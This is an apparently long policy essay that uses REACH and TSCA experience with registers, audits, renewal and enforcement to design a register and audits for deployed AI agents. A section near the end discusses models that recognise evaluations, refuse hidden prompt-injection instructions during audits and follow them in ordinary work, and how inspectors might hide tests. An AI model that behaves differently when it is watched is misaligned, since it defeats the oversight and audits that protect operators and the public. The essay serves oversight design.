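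A company can fill in a required field without meeting the requirement behind it. REACH requires a 90-day study from 100 tonnes a year, but a company that has not done one can fill the field by writing that its 28-day study found no harm. Under REACH, that argument works only if the company also shows that the substance is unreactive, insoluble and impossible to inhale, that the body does not seem to absorb it, and that people have little contact with it. German government researchers examined 35 attempts to skip the 90-day study on the specific grounds that REACH allows, and rejected 21 of them. All 35 came from dossiers that ECHA had already registered.

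Only the compliance check covers a dossier's content. ECHA's staff pick a dossier, compare its data with the legal requirements and, if something is missing, send the company a draft decision. A final decision follows, with a deadline for supplying the data.

### What ECHA's checks found

The first row below repeats the figure that ChemistryViews reported for high-tonnage dossiers. The others are ECHA's counts for single years.

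| Period | Compliance checks | Lacking required data |
|---|---|---|
| Up to the end of 2013 | 1,130 | 69% |
| 2016 | About 184 | 168 (91%) |
| 2018 | 286 | 211 (74%) |
| 2020 | 271 | 240 (89%) |

ECHA carried out 313 checks in 2024 (Bergeson & Campbell, *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers*, 2025). In 2025 it carried out 214, of which 190 were full checks and 24 looked only at particular points (CIRS Group, *ECHA Releases 2025 Annual Statistics on Chemical Evaluations*, 2026). ECHA had planned 200 full checks and attributes the shortfall in its evaluation work to computer problems and changes in its teams' capacity.

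It also adopted 208 final decisions on compliance checks in 2025. A final decision can come the year after the check that led to it, so 208 and 214 refer to different sets of dossiers, and dividing one by the other does not give a failure rate.

*ECHA's results on data quality in REACH* (Ylä-Mononen, 2018) breaks down the first ten years of checks by tonnage. Ylä-Mononen was ECHA's director of evaluation at the time.

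| Tonnes a year | Registered dossiers | Checked by the end of 2017 | Checks that led to a draft decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or more | 18,408 | 1,350 (7.3%) | 69% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 11,342 | 430 (3.8%) | 77% |
| 10 to 100 | 5,714 | 71 (1.2%) | 63% |
| 1 to 10 | 6,929 | 101 (1.5%) | 31% |

The main reasons for failure were that companies had not properly justified leaving out a test, or had inferred a result from a similar substance without documenting why the inference held. The lowest band probably did better because REACH requires much less of it.

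### From 5 per cent to 20 per cent

By the end of 2017 ECHA had exceeded the original minimum of 5 per cent only in the top tonnage band, though many of the smaller registrations were recent. The European Commission (2019) then proposed raising the minimum to 20 per cent, and the EU adopted the change. Under a joint plan, ECHA would also screen every dossier submitted before the 2018 deadline and start compliance checks on at least 30 per cent of substances. The plan was to reach 30 per cent by 2023 for substances above 100 tonnes a year and by 2027 for the rest.

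Screening is a quick, partly automated sort that picks out dossiers for a proper check. CIRS Group reports that ECHA has finished screening the high-tonnage dossiers and has checked 34.5 per cent of the substances above 100 tonnes. From 2021 to 2025, ECHA issued 1,198 decisions demanding 6,693 pieces of missing information.

Progress on smaller volumes looks slower. By the end of 2024 ECHA had checked 23 per cent of all registrations and 34 per cent of those at 100 tonnes or more, so the share below 100 tonnes must have been under 23 per cent. A year later the overall figure was 23.5 per cent.

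The rise since 2017 also overstates how much more checking ECHA has done. JD Supra (2024) reports that ECHA had checked about 15,000 registrations by the end of 2023, or 21 per cent, and so met its legal target. But at roughly 300 checks a year, it can have carried out only about 1,800 in those six years. Most of the increase must come from counting every company in a joint registration when ECHA checks the data they share. In 2025, for example, the 190 full checks covered more than 1,170 dossiers. This is a fair way to count shared data, since a missing study affects every company in the registration, but it is less convincing for what each company files on its own, such as the composition of its product. An agent register would have to distinguish in the same way between a vendor's shared tests and each customer's permissions.

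### The German study

The German Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) tried to assess the quality of dossiers across a whole tonnage band for the German Environment Agency (UBA). Springer and colleagues began with existing substances at 1,000 tonnes a year or more. They chose eight subjects, including damage to genes, harm to reproduction, breakdown in the environment and effects on wildlife. For each, they turned REACH's requirements into a decision tree, a chain of questions in which each answer determines the next, and worked through the dossiers with a web-based program.

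Each subject in a dossier received one of three main labels:

- "Compliant" meant that the required study was there, or that the dossier met the rules for doing without it.
- "Non-compliant" meant that it was not there, and neither was an acceptable substitute or excuse.
- "Complex" meant that the researchers could not decide with this method.

A dossier failed if it was non-compliant on even one subject, a rule the researchers called very conservative. Of the 1,814 dossiers, 58 per cent failed, 42 per cent were complex, and only one was compliant on every subject.

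Oertel, Menz and colleagues (2020), also at the institute, extended this work in part 3 of *REACH Compliance* to substances between 100 and 1,000 tonnes, with a slightly different set of eight subjects. They screened 2,053 dossiers, then randomly selected 500 for two more rounds of checks. In the "formal check", they tested each reason for omitting a study, and each inference from a similar substance, against the conditions in REACH. In the "refined check", they examined harder cases, such as those where a company had combined several weak studies into one argument. The percentages below are averages across the subjects, so they are not comparable with the 58 per cent for whole dossiers.

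| Tonnes a year and stage | Compliant | Non-compliant | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1,000, after screening | 24% | 8% | 67% |
| 100 to 1,000, after all three rounds | 45% | 24% | 31% |
| 1,000 or more, after all three rounds | 34% | 33% | 33% |

The share of entries found to be faulty tripled between the first row and the second because the researchers checked more thoroughly. A register that reports only the faults found in a quick screening will therefore greatly understate how many of its entries are faulty.

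After three rounds, nearly a third of the entries in the middle band were still complex. Many of these relied on studies that did not follow a standard method, so an expert would have to read each study to judge whether it was sound. If every complex entry were sound, 24 per cent of the entries in the band would be faulty, and if none were, 55 per cent would be. For the largest volumes, the range is 33 to 66 per cent. The true shares could be higher than these ranges, because "compliant" was partly a judgement on form. For example, the researchers checked that a company had justified using data from a similar substance, but not whether the science was right.

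The averages also hide large differences between subjects. In the middle band, harm to reproduction had the lowest share of non-compliant entries, at 9 per cent, but 76 per cent were complex, because the researchers would have had to search a company's other studies for warning signs to decide whether it owed the most demanding study. Effects on wildlife were easier to judge, and 46 per cent of those entries were non-compliant, so at least 46 per cent of the dossiers had a fault.

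For harm to the unborn, 56 per cent of entries were compliant in the middle volume band and 19 per cent in the top one. This does not show that companies with smaller volumes are more careful, because the top band requires studies in two species instead of one, and companies in the middle band had more time to learn from ECHA's guidance. Some of the faults were probably honest mistakes. The researchers suspected that companies had misread the rules on genetic damage, where each test result determines which test comes next.

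### Why the failure rates differ

ECHA mostly checks dossiers that it already suspects. According to JD Supra, in 2023 it concentrated on those that "may have data gaps". In 2025 it checked 13 dossiers from companies that had left a joint registration to file alone, and nearly all of them failed. Leaving was a good reason to check these companies, but their results are not evidence about the companies that stayed.

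An invented example shows how large the effect can be. A register has 10,000 entries, of which 3,000 are faulty. Screening flags 1,000 entries, of which 800 are faulty. If inspectors check 300 of the flagged entries, they will find about 240 faulty ones and report a failure rate of 80 per cent, although the rate for the whole register is 30 per cent. If the screening improves, the reported rate will rise even though no entry has become worse. Changes in screening may explain part of the year-to-year change in ECHA's rates.

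Checks by Britain's regulator, HSE, have a different selection effect. HSE checked only substances that were new since Britain left the EU system, because the postponed deadlines do not apply to them. It completed 13 checks in 2025, and six led to draft decisions. These results provide almost no evidence about the thousands of dossiers whose data are not yet due.

To estimate what share of a register's entries are faulty, an authority has to choose entries to check at random. If it checks 300 and finds 60 faulty, its estimate is 20 per cent. The standard error is the square root of 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 300, or about 2.3 percentage points, and multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95 per cent margin of about 4.5 points. The true rate is probably between 15.5 and 24.5 per cent. The margin is almost the same whether the register has 10,000 entries or a million. Halving it would take 1,200 checks.

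The margin covers only sampling error. If the inspectors could not reach a conclusion on another 30 entries, the result is between 20 and 30 per cent before allowing for that error. They should report those entries separately, as the German researchers did.

### What a company gains by leaving data out

Suppose a company would save €100,000 by omitting a study. If it thinks only about money, it will file the study when the chance of a check, multiplied by the loss if ECHA catches it, is greater than the saving. At a 5 per cent check rate, the loss must exceed €2 million (100,000 ÷ 0.05). At 20 per cent, it must exceed €500,000. Both figures assume that checks always find the omission, and they double if checks find only half of omissions.

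When ECHA finds that a company has omitted a required study, it usually asks for the missing data, so the company pays for the study later than it should have. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, paying €100,000 in five years' time is equivalent to paying about €78,000 today, so even a company that is certain to be caught gains about €22,000 by waiting. If the chance of a check is 20 per cent, the expected cost of omitting the study is about €16,000 and the gain is about €84,000. If the chance of a check is 5 per cent, the gain is about €96,000. On these assumptions, making checks four times as frequent reduces the gain by only about €12,000.

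Real companies have other reasons to file properly, such as keeping customers and protecting their reputations. Most also comply once ECHA asks. Ylä-Mononen counts 692 cases up to 2017 in which companies met the requirements by the deadline after a compliance check, and 114 in which they supplied nothing or an unacceptable excuse. Results for 2025 were worse. CIRS Group reports that about 70 per cent of companies had supplied the requested information, and that ECHA referred the other 30 per cent of cases to national authorities for enforcement.

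ECHA can also revoke registrations, and it made 206 decisions to do so in 2025. However, the examples in its annual report involve sanctions and companies that no longer exist.

After reading the data that companies submitted late, ECHA recommended that national authorities consider further measures in over 15 per cent of cases. Until then, people had been using those substances without protections that earlier data might have prompted.

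### Comparing an agent's entry with its records

An authority should be able to check agents far more often than ECHA checks chemicals, because much of the evidence is already in software. The completeness check could do more than look for blank fields. For example, Norvale's entry for its purchasing agent lists a security test in March and a change of model in June. A program could compare the dates and flag the test as outdated without an inspector.

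Excuses for skipping tests need similar treatment, since the German researchers spent most of their effort on them. REACH lets a company write a paragraph, but the agent form should offer a short list of accepted reasons, each tied to a fact that software can confirm. For example, if an agent has an email account, the form should not let its operator skip the test with hidden instructions by claiming that the agent "reads nothing from outside the company."

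To check permissions, an inspector needs to compare the operator's declaration with the agent's settings and access logs. The logs alone are not enough because they omit permissions the agent has never used. The next table continues the Norvale example with invented findings.

| Permission | In the entry | In the settings | In the past year's logs | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create orders of up to €5,000 | Yes | Yes | Used daily | The entry is correct |
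| Read the staff directory | Yes | Yes | Never used | The entry is correct, but Norvale should remove the permission |
| Change suppliers' bank details | No | Yes | Never used | The entry is false, although no harm has followed |
| Book contractors by email | No | Yes, through its email account | 14 bookings | The agent is working outside its declared purpose |

Norvale might not have known about the third permission, because an update to the ordering system could have added it for every user. This is a reason to begin with a correction instead of a fine, but the entry still misled anyone who relied on it.

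The operator also keeps the logs, so a dishonest operator could delete damaging entries. Inspectors can compare the logs with records held by others, such as bank statements, suppliers' order confirmations and the model supplier's bills. If Norvale's logs show 700 orders and its suppliers received 760, 60 orders are missing from the logs or came from somewhere else. ECHA's study audits are comparable, in that they check whether a laboratory followed good practice. ECHA requested 12 in 2025, 11 of them at random.

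### Repeating the tests

An inspector can also re-run the tests an operator declares. Repeating a chemical test might take another 90 days and more animals, but repeating an agent's test may take only an afternoon. The inspector needs the same configuration and test cases, as well as a safe copy of the systems the agent works with so that a trial order for hinges does not reach a real supplier.

The results will rarely match exactly, because the same agent can respond differently to the same input. If the operator reported that its agent resisted hidden instructions in 97 of 100 attempts and the inspector gets 91, the difference is six points with a standard error of about 3.3, so chance could explain it. With 1,000 attempts on each side and the same percentages, the standard error would be about one point, and chance would no longer be a plausible explanation. The entry should therefore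 include both the score and the number of attempts, since a bare "passed" is almost impossible to check.

Some fields will be hard to check this way. Logs can't show whether the deputy on the night contact list would answer the telephone, though an inspector could ring at two in the morning to find out. An operator's explanation of why the agent needs a permission is a judgement, and two reasonable inspectors may disagree about it. These entries are the register's equivalent of "complex", and whoever publishes an error rate should also report how many there are.

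### Random and targeted audits

An authority with enough staff for 500 audits a year might choose 300 entries at random and aim the other 200 at likely problems, such as operators that claim many exemptions, agents with wide powers and no recorded incidents, and customers that have stopped relying on their vendor's shared tests. If the random audits found 60 faulty entries and the targeted ones 140, the authority would estimate from the random audits alone that 20 per cent of the register is faulty. Pooling all 500 audits would give 40 per cent, which is too high because the targeted entries were chosen as likely to be faulty.

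The random part should include a separate draw from each tier. If only 5 per cent of the entries were in tier 1, a single draw of 300 would contain about 15 of the most powerful agents, too few to estimate their error rate well. The authority could instead draw 100 from each tier and weight the results by tier size. The margin of error for each tier would be wider than for a single draw of 300, at about eight points for an error rate of 20 per cent, but the authority would have an estimate for the agents that matter most.

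Smaller penalties would be enough if checks were frequent and automatic. If software compared every entry's permissions with the agent's settings once a month, it would almost certainly find a false declaration, and the penalty would only have to exceed what the operator had saved. Security tests would still need human audits. If an operator skips a €20,000 test and has a 10 per cent chance of being audited, the penalty would have to exceed €200,000. Returning the entry to provisional status for a few weeks is reasonable for an honest gap, but an operator that invented a result should face more than a delay. Using delay as the only penalty would repeat ECHA's mistake of charging late companies little more than punctual ones.

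### When the agent recognises the test

A solvent behaves the same way in the laboratory and the factory, but not every AI model behaves the same way in tests and in ordinary work. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) discusses models that recognise when they are being tested. Such a model might refuse a hidden instruction during an audit and follow it in ordinary work. Re-running a declared test would then confirm that the operator had reported the score honestly, even though the score misrepresented how the agent behaves in use.

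Inspectors could make tests harder to recognise by placing them in the agent's normal work. For example, they could add a quote from an invented supplier, whose web page contains a hidden instruction, to the real quotes that Norvale's agent collects one morning, and have the ordering system block any order to that supplier. But details such as a new web address or an odd price could reveal the test to the agent, and the inspectors may have no reliable way to tell whether this happened, so a good result would be weaker evidence of the agent's normal behaviour than it appears.

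Limits that work whatever the model does are safer to rely on. The cap in Norvale's ordering system rejects a €6,000 order whether or not the agent has noticed an inspector, and anyone can confirm this by submitting such an order by hand.

Inspectors cannot tell from a settings file whether Tallis's recruitment agent ranks people fairly. They would do better to take a random sample of decisions the agent made before anyone announced an audit, and have experienced recruiters judge the same applications without seeing its ranking. This is slow and expensive, and recruiters disagree with each other. But the agent made those decisions during ordinary work, so the audit cannot have influenced them.

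## Keeping entries current

An agent's entry may be accurate when an inspector checks it but out of date a month later because the agent no longer exists. The TSCA Inventory had a similar problem for almost forty years, because substances stayed on the list after production stopped.

The law required the EPA to keep the list "current", a word still in the U.S. Code's *Reporting and retention of information*. But nobody had to report that a substance had gone out of use. Each entry was for a substance, not a company, so a manufacturer that closed its solvent plant had no entry to cancel, and others might still be making the solvent. The manufacturer also had a reason not to report the closure, because it could start production again without a review if the solvent stayed on the list. By 2017 the list had grown to about 85,000 chemicals, and the trade magazine Chemical Processing reported a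 common view that it was misleading because many of them had probably gone out of use.

### The reset

The 2016 amendments made the EPA sort the list into active and inactive substances. *TSCA Inventory Notification (Active-Inactive) Requirements* (2017) gave manufacturers and importers 180 days to report every listed substance they had made or imported commercially in the ten years to 21 June 2016. The agency then published a draft, and companies that only process chemicals had until 5 October 2018 to report anything missing from it. One company's notice made a substance active for everyone. Substances that nobody reported became inactive, unless the EPA already had equivalent evidence, such as a recent production report.

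Inactive substances stayed on the list because Congress barred the EPA from using the reset to remove any. A company that wants to make an inactive substance again only has to notify the agency, and it can start the next day without the review that a new chemical gets.

In February 2019 EPA (2019) announced the result. After more than 90,000 responses, less than half of the list was active.

| Date | Substances listed | Active | Inactive |
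|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 86,228 | 40,655 (47%) | 45,573 |
| March 2020 | 86,405 | 41,484 (48%) | 44,921 |
| August 2025 | 86,862 | 42,578 (49%) | 44,284 |

The later rows use totals from EPA's *Now Available* (2020) and *Now Available* (2025). The EPA planned another update for winter 2026, but its *How to Access the TSCA Inventory* still gave the 2025 figures in June 2026.

The active list now has the same fault as the old one, because the rule has no procedure for moving a substance from active to inactive when production stops. The EPA said it might write one later. Between 2019 and 2025 the whole list grew by 634 substances and the active part by 1,923, so about 1,290 substances must have moved from inactive to active. Half of them moved in the first thirteen months, which suggests that some companies had missed the reset. EPA's *TSCA Inventory Notification (Active-Inactive)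 Rule* records that the agency announced in January 2021 that it would reopen reporting for the same ten years, then decided not to.

Cost is a weak reason for compiling an inventory only once. The EPA estimated that a typical company would spend $1,188 to report eighteen substances, or $66 each.

### What "active" does not show

The EPA's announcement described the active substances as "currently in commerce", which goes well beyond the evidence. A substance that one company last made in July 2006 counts as active. The ten-year period had already ended 32 months before the results came out.

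The EPA first proposed asking companies for production dates and whether they made, imported or processed each substance. Companies objected that the dates would be hard to find and that some records no longer existed. The agency dropped both questions because it did not need the answers to sort the list. An entry therefore includes the substance's activity status, but not its last production date, quantity or use.

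The evidence is even weaker for a substance that returns from inactive status, because a company only has to intend to make it within 90 days. If the plan falls through after the EPA has changed the status, the substance stays active, since another company may have relied on the change and started production.

The EPA collects quantities separately, through its Chemical Data Reporting rule. Every four years, companies report the substances they made or imported in amounts of at least 25,000 pounds (about 11 tonnes) a year at a single site. For some substances already under TSCA restrictions, the threshold is 2,500 pounds. The reports also cover uses and the number of workers exposed. The 2024 round covered production from 2020 to 2023, so if a solvent's output tripled in 2025, the EPA might not find out until 2028. A substance missing from several rounds stays listed as active, since a company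 may be making it in smaller amounts.

REACH requires each company to update its own dossier when something changes. The law originally said only "without undue delay", but in 2020 the European Commission set time limits ranging from three months for most administrative changes to twelve months for a revised safety assessment. The three-month limit also applies when a company stops making a substance. ECHA then sets the registered quantity to zero and keeps the file. It can do this because a REACH registration belongs to one company, as an agent's entry would belong to one operator.

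### How quickly a list of agents goes out of date

Three months is a long time for an agent. Suppose that half of all deployments end within 90 days, and that a deployment's chance of ending tomorrow does not depend on its age. The share of a snapshot still running after *t* days is then 0.5 to the power of *t*/90. (A deployment that only moves to a new model keeps its entry, so it has not ended.)

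Real deployments are probably more mixed. In the last column of the table, half of the snapshot is trials with a half-life of 30 days and half is established agents with a half-life of two years. All these lifetimes are invented.

| Days after the snapshot | Still running, one half-life of 90 days | Still running, trials and established agents |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 79% | 74% |
| 90 | 50% | 52% |
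| 180 | 25% | 43% |
| 365 | 6% | 35% |

The two columns are nearly the same at 90 days but far apart after a year. An authority that measured survival only at 90 days could not tell which kind of population it had, so it should follow a sample of entries for at least a year before deciding how often operators must confirm them.

Without removals, entries for ended deployments would accumulate quickly. If 10,000 deployments are running at any time and their half-life is 90 days, operators must launch about 28,000 a year to replace those that end. If a register kept every entry marked "active", fewer than half would be correct after four and a half months, a point the TSCA Inventory took decades to reach.

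### Four ways to keep entries current

| Remedy | Who bears the cost | How it fails | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry with renewal | The operator, for a few minutes per entry each time | Operators renew everything without looking, or the reminder goes to someone who has left | Operators renew agents whose credentials no longer work, or agents with lapsed entries keep placing orders |
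| Automatic signals from running agents | Makers of agent software, who build the signal, and the authority, which receives it | A fault or a deliberate block makes a running agent look dead | Many agents fall silent at the same moment, or a bank receives an order from a silent one |
| Reports triggered by change | The operator, but only when something changes | The operator does not notice the change, or nobody is left to report it | Usually it does not show until an audit |
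| Updates from hosting platforms | The platform, which will probably pass the cost on | Agents on private hardware are missing, and a move between platforms looks like an ending | A random search finds the missing agents, and a near-identical agent appears elsewhere the next day |

TSCA already uses expiry for trade secrets. Under the 2016 amendments, a company's claim that information is confidential lasts at most ten years. Beveridge & Diamond explain that to keep the claim, the company must resubmit it with reasons at least 30 days before it expires, and that the EPA must send a warning at least 60 days before expiry. The first claims began to expire in June 2026, and EPA (2026) published a list of expiring claims that April. The law firm advises companies to check that the EPA has their current contact details, since a warning sent to a former employee is easy to miss. This design is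 still much better than that of the active list, because a company that does nothing loses its protection. An operator that does nothing should likewise lose its listing, and with it the right to run the agent.

The right renewal interval depends on how long agents last. If half stop running within 90 days and operators report nothing between renewals, the share of listed agents still running would average 89 per cent with renewal every 30 days, 72 per cent with renewal every 90 days, and 33 per cent with yearly renewal. A company with 300 deployments that spends two minutes on each renewal would need about 120 hours a year to renew every 30 days and 40 hours to renew every 90 days. It seems reasonable to ask for monthly renewal in tier 1, which holds the agents with the widest powers, and quarterly renewal in the other tiers.

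Automatic signals take the operator almost no effort once they work. Each day, the software could send the entry's number, a fingerprint of the configuration and the number of actions taken, without any content. However, a missing signal would not show whether an agent was idle or deleted. Norvale might have a stocktaking agent that runs only in December, and for the rest of the year it would look the same as one that Norvale had deleted. The signal should therefore also report whether the agent's credentials still work, so it has to come from the company's identity service as well as from the agent.

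A worse weakness of signals is that a forgotten agent keeps sending them. If an agent keeps running after the employee who built it leaves, the register will still show a healthy entry every morning.

Of the four remedies, only reports triggered by change can give the reason for a change, such as a new purpose. But a missing report is indistinguishable from no change, and a bankrupt operator is unlikely to send one. Corrections also have to be easy. EPA's *Revocation of Guidelines for Making Corrections to the TSCA Inventory* explains that, since April 2022, a company may have to file the notice meant for a new chemical to correct a substance's listed identity. Some companies will presumably leave the mistake uncorrected. An operator should be able to correct an agent's entry in minutes.

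Hosting platforms can supply facts that operators forget. Elsayed and Jones would fill in entries from the platform and add results from tests that run continually, so that the record keeps being updated. The platform's records show when a customer deletes an agent, but they may not show that the agent's key to the ordering system still works or that the customer has rebuilt the same agent somewhere else.

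Expiry and signals work best together, because each reveals problems that the other misses. If signals arrive but nobody renews the entry, the agent may have no one supervising it. The authority should contact the operator at once and, if nobody answers within a few days, ask the platform to suspend the agent. If the operator renews the entry but no signals arrive, either the signal is broken or the operator is renewing without checking. Reports of change would still be needed for facts that only a person knows, and platform data could supply the rest where a platform exists.

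### Keeping ended agents on the record

Suppose Norvale shuts down its purchasing agent on 30 June 2028. In February 2030 a supplier sues over an order from May 2028, and the only lead is the agent's number on the payment. If the authority had deleted the entry, nobody could use the number to trace the agent. The authority should therefore mark the entry as ended, keep it, and never give its number to another agent.

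The ended entry would need to show:

- the start and end dates, and whether the end date comes from the operator's report, the last signal or the platform;
- every earlier version with its dates, so that the supplier's lawyer can see which limits applied in May 2028;
- the operator, and whoever took over its obligations if it has closed or been sold;
- who holds the logs, and until when;
- links to any agent that it replaced or that replaced it;
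- confirmation that the operator revoked the credentials and stopped any sub-agents.

When an entry lapses without a report, the registry should mark it "unconfirmed", not "ended". Marking it "ended" could be dangerous, because inspectors would stop looking for an agent that might still be running. The registry should change the status to "ended" only when the operator or the platform confirms that the agent's credentials no longer work.

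TSCA made companies keep the records behind their reset notices for five years. Five years from the day an agent ends is a sensible starting point for keeping its logs too, though some legal claims can arise later. Because full traces are bulky and sensitive, operators could delete most of their content after a year and keep only the instance numbers, times and actions for the full five. The entry itself is small enough for the authority to keep permanently.

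Restarting an ended agent should take more than the simple notice that TSCA requires for an inactive chemical. The chemical will not have changed, but an agent that comes back after a year may need a different model, and the systems it connects to will have changed. The agent could keep its number if it stays within its declared bounds, but the operator should first confirm every field and repeat the tests its tier requires. If no signal arrives within 30 days of the planned restart, the entry should go back to "ended" so that an abandoned plan does not leave the agent listed as running.

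## Turning a register into oversight

An inspector has found that Norvale's purchasing agent can change suppliers' bank details, a permission missing from its register entry. Norvale could correct the entry in a minute, but the agent could still send the company's money to a thief. To get the permission removed, the authority needs legal power and enough evidence and staff to use it.

The EPA had a list of tens of thousands of chemicals and the power to ban any of them, but GAO told Congress in 2013 that the agency had banned or limited only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals.

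### The asbestos ban

If the EPA found that an existing chemical posed an unreasonable risk, section 6 of the original TSCA let it impose measures ranging from warning labels to a total ban. The agency had to choose one that gave adequate protection "using the least burdensome requirements". If a company challenged the rule, a court had to set it aside unless "substantial evidence" supported it, a stricter test than most federal regulations face.

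The EPA struggled to ban even asbestos, which doctors had long known causes lung cancer. The agency began work in 1979, reviewed more than a hundred studies, and in 1989 banned almost all asbestos products in three stages. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives over thirteen years, or 148 if it discounted future lives as economists discount future money, and would cost $450 million to $800 million. Companies sued, and a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban in 1991.

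In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit agreed that asbestos was toxic and that TSCA was a proper law for controlling it, but objected to how the EPA had arrived at a ban. The agency had compared only a world with no new rules to one with no asbestos. It had not calculated how many lives it could save with labels or stricter workplace controls, or at what cost. The court said the agency should have worked through the options from the least burdensome up and could not "simply skip several rungs".

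The EPA had also refused to assess the materials that would replace asbestos, although some of them cause cancer too. Brakes and similar parts accounted for nearly three-quarters of the deaths the EPA hoped to prevent. But a study the agency had commissioned left doubts about whether asbestos-free brakes would be safe in cars designed for asbestos ones. If those brakes worked less well, the ban might have caused more road deaths than the cancer deaths it prevented.

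Banning asbestos pipe, for example, would save about three lives for $128 million to $227 million, or $43 million to $76 million each. The EPA replied that the true benefit was larger, because it had counted only the lives saved by the year 2000. The judges would not let the agency use uncounted benefits to justify a cost of any size, especially since it had chosen the short period itself.

They had a point about the brakes, since an agency that bans a product ought to ask what people will use instead. But the duty to estimate the cost of every milder measure was so heavy that, according to Bergeson and Engler, many people thought the EPA could never meet it. The court confirmed in a clarification, reprinted in Environmental Law Reporter (1992), that the agency could still ban products that companies had already stopped making. Rothschild (2024), in a Harvard law journal, describes how the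 EPA then stopped seeking bans under TSCA, which people came to regard as a dead letter. Meanwhile, the EU and several other countries largely banned asbestos, GAO pointed out in 2009.

### What Congress changed in 2016

The Lautenberg Act removed the words "least burdensome". The EPA must now decide, without considering cost, whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk, including to workers and other heavily exposed groups. If the risk is unreasonable, the agency has to regulate the chemical, and considers cost only in choosing how. Congress also added deadlines. The EPA has three years to evaluate a chemical, with a possible six-month extension, and normally two more years to issue a final rule.

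The agency has missed most of these deadlines. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) found that the EPA set the scope of its first ten evaluations on time, then missed all but one of the later deadlines for those chemicals. Bergeson and Engler count 15 finished evaluations and five final rules, all of which are in court. The EPA published six more evaluations by 31 December 2025, the deadline in a court-ordered settlement, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA Publishes Final Risk Evaluation for 1,3-Butadiene*. A seventh followed in May 2026. That makes about 22 chemicals in ten years. At this pace, the EPA would need about 190 years to evaluate 1 per cent of the substances on its active list.

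The settlement requires ten more evaluations by the end of 2026. At the end of June, Beveridge & Diamond could find published drafts of only three.

Courts can also overturn finished rules. On 15 September 2026 the Fifth Circuit struck down the EPA's 2024 rule on methylene chloride, a solvent, along with the finding of unreasonable risk behind it. According to *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026), the judges found that substantial evidence did not support the agency's risk assessment and that the agency had not used the best available science. Congress had removed the requirement that defeated the asbestos ban but kept the demanding substantial-evidence standard. That standard can also help those who want stricter rules. In May another court sent back a rule on the flame retardant decaBDE because the EPA lacked substantial evidence for leaving some sources of exposure unregulated.

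The agency has to produce this evidence with fewer people. *The EPA's Fiscal Year 2026 Top Management Challenges* (EPA Office of Inspector General, 2026) warns that staffing in the chemicals office has not kept pace with the work Congress added in 2016. In July 2025 the EPA announced a cut in its total staff from 16,155 to 12,448. Its authority to charge companies fees for work under TSCA expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again, according to *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (Bergeson, 2026). Industry also has reason to worry about delay, because a missed deadline has left states free to write their own rules for more than a dozen chemicals, as *Delays in EPA's Chemical Risk Analyses Invite State Regulations* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports.

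### Restriction and authorisation under REACH

REACH gives the EU two ways to control a substance after registration. The first, restriction, works roughly like section 6. ECHA or a national government argues that a substance poses an unacceptable risk across the EU, two expert committees examine the risk and the economic effects, and the Commission decides together with the member states. Companies can sell the substance until the restriction takes effect.

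Under authorisation, the company has to make the case for using a substance. The EU puts a substance of very high concern, such as one that causes cancer, on a list with a date after which nobody may use it without permission. A company that wants to continue must show that it controls the risk adequately, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. If its evidence is too weak, it has to stop, whereas companies could carry on using asbestos when the EPA's evidence against it was too weak.

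The drawback is that somebody has to decide every application. In May 2025, Commission vice-president Stéphane Séjourné said he wanted "fewer individual authorisations and more global restrictions", according to Agence Europe's *Revision of REACH regulation will be guided by “speeding up procedures”*. He was describing a revision of REACH that the Commission had promised since 2020.

The revision never reached Parliament. The Commission's internal review board rejected a draft in September 2025, and on 27 April 2026 the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, told members of the European Parliament that no proposal would follow. National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) reports her reason: companies needed legal certainty, and this was the wrong time to reopen the law. The decision covers the Commission's current term. The Council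 of the European Union's *REACH Regulation* (2026) states that the Commission will instead simplify the rules through committees of national officials, who can amend the technical annexes, and will strengthen enforcement against imports.

Many of the register's faults will therefore last for years, because the revision was supposed to improve dossier quality as well as restriction and authorisation. Polymer registration also appears to be no longer under consideration, according to Lorusso's *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?* (2026). The EU can still use its existing powers in the meantime. It is preparing a restriction on PFAS, with decisions expected by the end of 2026, as Agence Europe's *Jessika Roswall warns of EU’s dependence on fossil fuels* reports.

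Enforcement is a weakness, because even a well-designed restriction does little about imports that nobody inspects. In a recent campaign, inspectors from 29 countries carried out 2,603 checks. A third of the substances in imported mixtures lacked the required registration, and 16 per cent of the restricted substances they checked did not comply with the rules. The campaign was targeted, so the rates for all imports may be lower.

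### Trade secrets in the chemical registers

Members of the public can also act on a register if they can read it. Under the original TSCA, companies could claim that a chemical's identity or other information was a trade secret, and the EPA did not routinely challenge those claims. GAO told Congress that, as a result, nobody knew how many were warranted. A worker with a rash might find the substance he handled listed only under a vague generic name.

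Since 2016, a company has had to justify most confidentiality claims when it makes them, as well as when it renews them after ten years. Once a chemical is on the market, the EPA must review nearly every claim to keep its identity secret, and at least a quarter of other claims. Health and safety studies generally get no protection. Doctors, emergency crews and state officials can see secret information if they agree to conditions.

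ECHA publishes much more by default. Its website gives free access to a substance's hazard classification and the results of the health and environmental studies in the dossier. A company can ask ECHA to withhold certain other details, such as its own name, if it explains what harm publication would do. ECHA normally withholds exact tonnages, precise uses and the links between a supplier and its customers, because REACH presumes that publishing them would do harm, but it may release even these in an emergency.

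Both systems mostly balance public health against a company's business interests. An AI agent's entry in a register needs a further test, because some of the facts in it would help a criminal.

### What to publish about an agent

A thief could search a fully public register for agents that run a model with a known weakness, can pay any bank account and have no daily payment limit. He would also find the names of the people supervising them, which would help him write a convincing email. Without the register, he would have to probe companies one at a time.

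A register that only officials could read would avoid this, but it would not help an applicant who wants to know whether an agent rejected her, or a supplier trying to verify a suspicious order. Journalists and competitors could not check the entries that officials had no time to read, and an authority that neglected its register would face less embarrassment.

A mixed design can give each group what it needs.

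| Part of the entry | Who can see it |
|---|---|
| Register number, operator, status, whether anyone has examined the entry, address for complaints | Everyone |
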